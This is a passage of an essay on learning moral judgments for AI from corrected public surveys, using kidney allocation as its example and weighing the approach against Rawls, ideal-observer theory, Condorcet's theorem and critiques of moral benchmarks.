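Next, respondents choose between patients whose features conflict, because people seem to be better at saying which features matter than how much they matter. On the team's website, respondents could also choose to flip a coin, which helps to show what differences they consider too small to matter. A machine-learning program uses the listed features to model each person's choices. Since people recognize these features as reasons, someone inspecting the model may be able to see why it favours a patient.

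The researchers then adjust the model to predict what the person would choose without three kinds of error:

- **Ignorance.** Researchers give some respondents no background information and others a little, a moderate amount or a lot. If the information changes people's answers, and they agree that it is relevant, the researchers can estimate what less informed respondents would have said with it.
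- **Confusion.** Researchers vary how much people have to consider at once, for example by describing patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If someone puts great weight on a feature only when there are nine, confusion may be the reason. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it is hard to tell confusion from a sincere view that the feature's importance depends on the others.
- **Bias.** Researchers hide features such as race, check whether the choices still favour one group, and correct for any gap.

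They would treat the effects of wording and order in a similar way, by predicting the judgment of someone who had seen both versions.

Finally, researchers can combine the individual models into a model of a group, though Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg don't say which aggregation rule to use. They call the method *artificial improved democracy* and suggest other uses for it. For instance, patients who join early cancer trials often overestimate their chance of benefiting, and researchers could use the method to estimate how many would still join if they knew the odds.

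The idea of correcting opinion statistically comes from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall. He argued in the 1970s that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they knew more about it, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study as confirmation. Their own corrections are still mostly a plan, which they call rough and say they have not fully tested.

### Whose standards do the corrections apply?

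Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim they are not imposing outside standards on anyone. Nearly everybody criticizes other people's moral judgments as ignorant, confused or biased, so correcting for these errors holds people to standards they already accept.

A respondent might say that race should not count, yet make choices that fit a model giving a patient one point for each year of life gained and three points for being white. Under that model, a white patient who would gain 10 years scores 13 and is chosen over a black patient who would gain 12. Without the points for race, the black patient is chosen, 12 to 10. The correction may surprise the respondent, but it follows from her own view that race should not count.

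Hiding patients' race from her might not be enough. If the descriptions include postcodes, she may favour districts where most residents are white, and part of her racial preference will show up as a weight on postcode. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would compare how often black and white patients get a kidney when their other features are equal. Researchers need to know the patients' race to do this, even though the program that ranks patients does not.

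But the researchers also have to decide which other features should be equal, and they can't learn this from her answer. Suppose black patients have spent less time on the waiting list because doctors diagnosed them later. The researchers will leave the resulting gap in place if they treat waiting time as a legitimate feature, but remove it if they treat waiting time as a sign of unequal access to doctors. Someone who says that race should not count could accept either choice.

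The claim about people's own standards also fails for a respondent who sincerely thinks that race should count, because by his standards there is nothing to correct. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg appeal to the consensus among their respondents, and add that one could exclude race on other grounds. Both are good reasons for a hospital to ignore race, but they rely on standards that he rejects. People also disagree about less extreme cases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count favouritism towards family and friends as a bias, but many parents would say that they ought to put their own children first, though not if they were the surgeon.

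A person's stated view is not always better than the one her choices suggest. If she says that dependents should not count but keeps choosing parents, she may be biased towards parents, or she may have discovered that she was wrong about dependents, and the only way to find out which is to ask her.

These difficulties are less serious when a tool has one user. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, consider AI for people who want to improve morally by their own values. Such a person can ignore advice that seems wrong, unlike a patient who is denied a kidney under a hospital's corrected policy.

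Sinnott-Armstrong developed the approach for general readers in *Moral AI* (2024), written with Conitzer and the data scientist Jana Schaich Borg. According to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, the book argues that rules alone are not enough because they need endless exceptions and because duties conflict, as when a surgeon has two patients and one kidney. Learning from examples also has problems, including opaque reasoning and moral views that some people find reprehensible. The book recommends combining the two approaches and again uses kidney allocation as its example. It also discusses how to make companies take ethics seriously and how to train their staff, which the 2021 paper leaves out. These topics matter because a firm in a hurry to release a product might well skip the corrections.

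### Rawls's competent judges

Seventy years earlier, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951) had proposed a stricter way to keep errors out. Rawls would use only judgments made under good conditions by people who are fit to judge, instead of correcting everybody's judgments.

A *competent judge*, in Rawls's sense, needs no more than normal intelligence, but must know the facts, keep an open mind, try to allow for their own prejudices, and be able to imagine what each of the conflicting interests means to the person who has it. Rawls doesn't require judges to accept any particular moral principle, because he wants to use their agreement as evidence for principles, and choosing judges for their principles would make that circular.

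He then keeps only their *considered judgments*. None of the answers in Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey would qualify, because the patients were hypothetical.

| Rawls's condition | Answers in the kidney survey |
|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to gain or fear from the decision | Yes |
| The conflict of interests is real, not hypothetical | No |
| The judge has looked into the facts and heard both sides | No; respondents took about 15 seconds a pair |
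| The judge feels certain | Not recorded |
| Competent judges give the same answer at other times | Not tested, but later studies found frequent reversals on close pairs |
| The judge does not consciously derive the answer from a principle | Not recorded |

Rawls also prefers cases that are familiar and not especially difficult. This makes it harder to measure how much weight people give each feature, because the most informative choices are the close ones, on which people waver. His procedure might show which features matter, but it would discard much of the evidence about how much they matter.

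The next step is to look for principles that would give the same verdicts if someone applied them deliberately. Rawls also requires that competent judges be willing to accept the principles after open discussion, and that the principles help settle cases people find difficult. When a principle conflicts with a few of their judgments, the judges should come to feel that those judgments were mistaken. In his example, people who blame someone for a trait he could not have avoided often withdraw the blame when shown that it conflicts with a principle they accept.

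In this example, people correct themselves after hearing a reason. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's program would instead predict the correction. This is much faster and can be done in the middle of the night, but people get no chance to object that the principle behind the correction is wrong.

Rawls's principles could also conflict with the public's views about who should get a kidney. He holds that when people compete for a good, the relevant characteristics are the needs, wants or likings it can satisfy. If they are competing for food, their need for food is relevant, but not the number of letters in their surnames. On this view a patient's past drinking seems irrelevant to who gets a kidney, yet most people in the Duke team's early surveys wanted it to count. When claims are equally strong and only one person can have the good, Rawls would let the claimants draw cards.

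### Ideal observers, and whether anyone can check them

The standard for the corrections comes from *ideal-observer theory*, the view that an action should be judged by how an informed and impartial observer would react to it. David Hume and Adam Smith held early versions, and Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern one in the early 1950s. Many versions require an omniscient observer, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg require only one who is informed, rational and impartial.

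Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also make a weaker claim than some ideal-observer theorists. They say only that an ideal observer's approval is evidence that an action is right, since an ideal observer should know what is wrong if anyone does. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, defends the theory that an action is right *because* an ideal observer would approve of it.

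Critics object that ordinary people cannot know how an omniscient being would react. Kawall replies that reliable predictions are enough for knowledge, and that we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. But people learn to predict bats by watching them, and since nobody has watched an ideal observer, nobody can check how often predictions about one come true.

Researchers could still run a partial check by giving a new group plenty of time and information, hiding the patients' race, and seeing whether models built and corrected from other people's answers predict this group's choices. Success would show that the program can predict better-informed people, although these people would still not be ideal. Researchers could also show respondents their corrected judgments and ask whether they accept them. That would catch some bad corrections, but a prejudiced person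 might reject a good one. Kawall quotes the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, who recommends dialogue because other people may notice a prejudice that its holder cannot see.

### From "people think it counts" to "it counts"

Suppose the corrections work perfectly, and researchers learn that informed and impartial people would treat dependents as morally relevant. That is still a fact about what people would judge, so concluding that dependents really are relevant requires a further premise. Without that premise, the argument derives an "ought" from an "is".

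In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni make this objection to the use of Moral Machine data. The data describe what visitors wanted a car to do, and it doesn't follow that a car ought to do it. They acknowledge that Awad and colleagues presented the experiment as descriptive. But some members of that team then used the data for a voting system meant to decide what a car should do.

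One reply is that people's judgments are evidence of which features are morally relevant. The missing premise is then that people who judge under good conditions are usually right about what is relevant. This is roughly Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's position, and on this view the corrections matter because they are supposed to improve the evidence.

A second reply appeals to democratic legitimacy. The public pays for public hospitals, so it has some right to see its values represented there, whether or not those values are correct. This avoids the objection by concluding that the hospital should give weight to dependents because the public wants it to, not because dependents are in fact relevant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also use this argument and add that people may be less willing to support a hospital that ignores their values.

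Correcting public judgments tends to weaken their legitimacy, however, because elections get their authority from votes people actually cast, and nobody has actually made a corrected judgment. Marshall faced this problem when he repeated his argument in a 1976 dissent, when most of the court upheld Georgia's new death-penalty law. Elected legislators had passed the law, while Marshall was appealing to what the public would have thought with better information. He may have been right about that, but his opponents could say that the real public was on their side. A hospital could reduce this problem by publishing both the original and the corrected results and letting the public decide whether to accept the corrections.

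The third reply is that morality consists in the right kind of judgment. If an action is right because ideal observers would approve of it, there is no gap between their approval and its rightness. But this closes the gap only for ideal observers, not for a survey sample. A cruder theory, on which morality consists in whatever most people now think, would close it for surveys too, but would also imply that the first people to oppose slavery were wrong until they had persuaded a majority.

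### A hundred and one judges

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that gives a precise reason to treat a crowd's judgment as evidence. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each judge is more likely than not to be right, and the judges' errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one judge. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty.

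With three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

With 101 judges, the result depends heavily on which side of 50 per cent they fall.

| Chance that each judge is right | Chance that a majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2% |
| 45% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 84% |
| 60% | 98% |

These figures are a strong argument for correcting judgments before counting them. If better information raised each person's accuracy from 45 to 55 per cent, the majority would go from usually wrong to usually right. But a correction that made people slightly less accurate could have the opposite effect.

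Independence is hard to achieve. Each judge might still be right 60 per cent of the time overall, but 65 per cent of the time on ordinary questions and 40 per cent on the one question in five where something misleads them all. A majority of 101 such judges will get almost every ordinary question right and almost every misleading one wrong, so it will be right about 80 per cent of the time, instead of the 98 per cent it would reach if the judges were independent. A million judges would do no better than 80 per cent, because adding people cancels out random noise but not a shared bias.

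People who grow up in one society share teachers, laws and newspapers, which can mislead them all in the same way. When Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between black and white people, in 1958, 4 per cent approved, compared with 94 per cent in 2021. If the earlier majority was wrong, at least one of Condorcet's assumptions must have failed, because independent judges who were each right more than half the time would almost never produce such a large majority for the wrong answer.

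It isn't clear that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method would have helped in 1958. Many respondents would have said openly that race mattered in marriage, so their verdicts would have matched their stated views. The method could still have worked if their opposition to interracial marriage depended on false beliefs about race, because researchers could have supplied the facts and measured how their judgments changed. But researchers who shared those beliefs would not have known which facts to supply.

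The surgeon faces a smaller version of this problem. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that he can be more confident if a model of his own corrected judgments agrees with him. Agreement suggests that tiredness has not misled him, but the program learned from his earlier choices, so it may repeat any mistake he makes when wide awake and that nobody has identified as a bias.

Condorcet's theorem also assumes there is a correct answer. If Gert is right that informed and impartial people can acceptably rank some harms differently, a large majority favoring the younger patient may show only which of two acceptable choices is more popular.

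### Would experts do better?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg are doubtful about avoiding the public's errors by leaving the decision to a hospital's ethics committee. Committee members rarely have time to review all the information, may listen to some colleagues more than others, and are prone to groupthink. Their values can also differ from those of the community.

Training in ethics doesn't seem to remove the problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had already found that the order in which cases are presented affects philosophers' judgments. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports a later experiment in which wording affected them too. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues were no less affected, and neither were those the researchers told to pause and consider other ways of describing the case. This is discouraging for any correction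 that relies on giving people more time to think.

Despite these experiments, philosophers may still be better than other people at some things. Among visitors to the Moral Sense Test, those who had read moral philosophy were more likely to give a sufficient explanation of their judgments. But susceptibility to wording is one of the errors the corrections are supposed to remove, so philosophers' uncorrected answers would be a poor standard for everyone else's.

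Experts have a clearer advantage on matters of fact. A kidney specialist can say how long a 70-year-old's transplant is likely to last, and a respondent who knew this would have less need to use age as a proxy. Someone who has spent years on dialysis knows better than most philosophers what waiting is like, and Rawls counted this kind of knowledge as part of competence. So it seems sensible for doctors and patients to supply the information and for the public to judge how much it should matter. Those who choose the information will still influence the result to some extent, so they should publish what they told respondents.

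### What a moral benchmark would measure

A designer with a set of corrected judgments might want to score other AI systems against them. AI researchers do this with *benchmarks*, which are sets of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. A score is meaningful only if the questions have correct answers, so anyone who builds such a test assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them.

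Philosophers dispute both assumptions. According to *emotivists*, a person who says "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude, which is neither true nor false. *Error theorists* think that all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take a side in this dispute, but they object that builders of benchmarks assume one without arguing for it. They imagine a company that advertises its car as more ethical than a competitor's because it matches the Moral Machine data closely. The company has measured only the car's agreement with the people who answered. Even if there are moral facts, they add, a car will meet rare situations that no set of test questions includes.

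They recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because people are then more likely to ask whose values a system has. This would answer much of the objection. A company that reported "82 per cent agreement with the corrected judgments of 1,000 Americans" would not be assuming any moral facts, and a buyer could ask who the Americans were and who corrected their judgments.

Moral opinions could also be right or wrong without there being moral facts independent of everyone's attitudes. On Kawall's theory, whether they are right depends on how ideal observers would react. A benchmark based on that theory would need those observers' answers, which researchers can only predict. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they don't aim to tell people what is really moral. But they also say that corrected judgments are evidence of what is right, which can be true only if there are correct answers.
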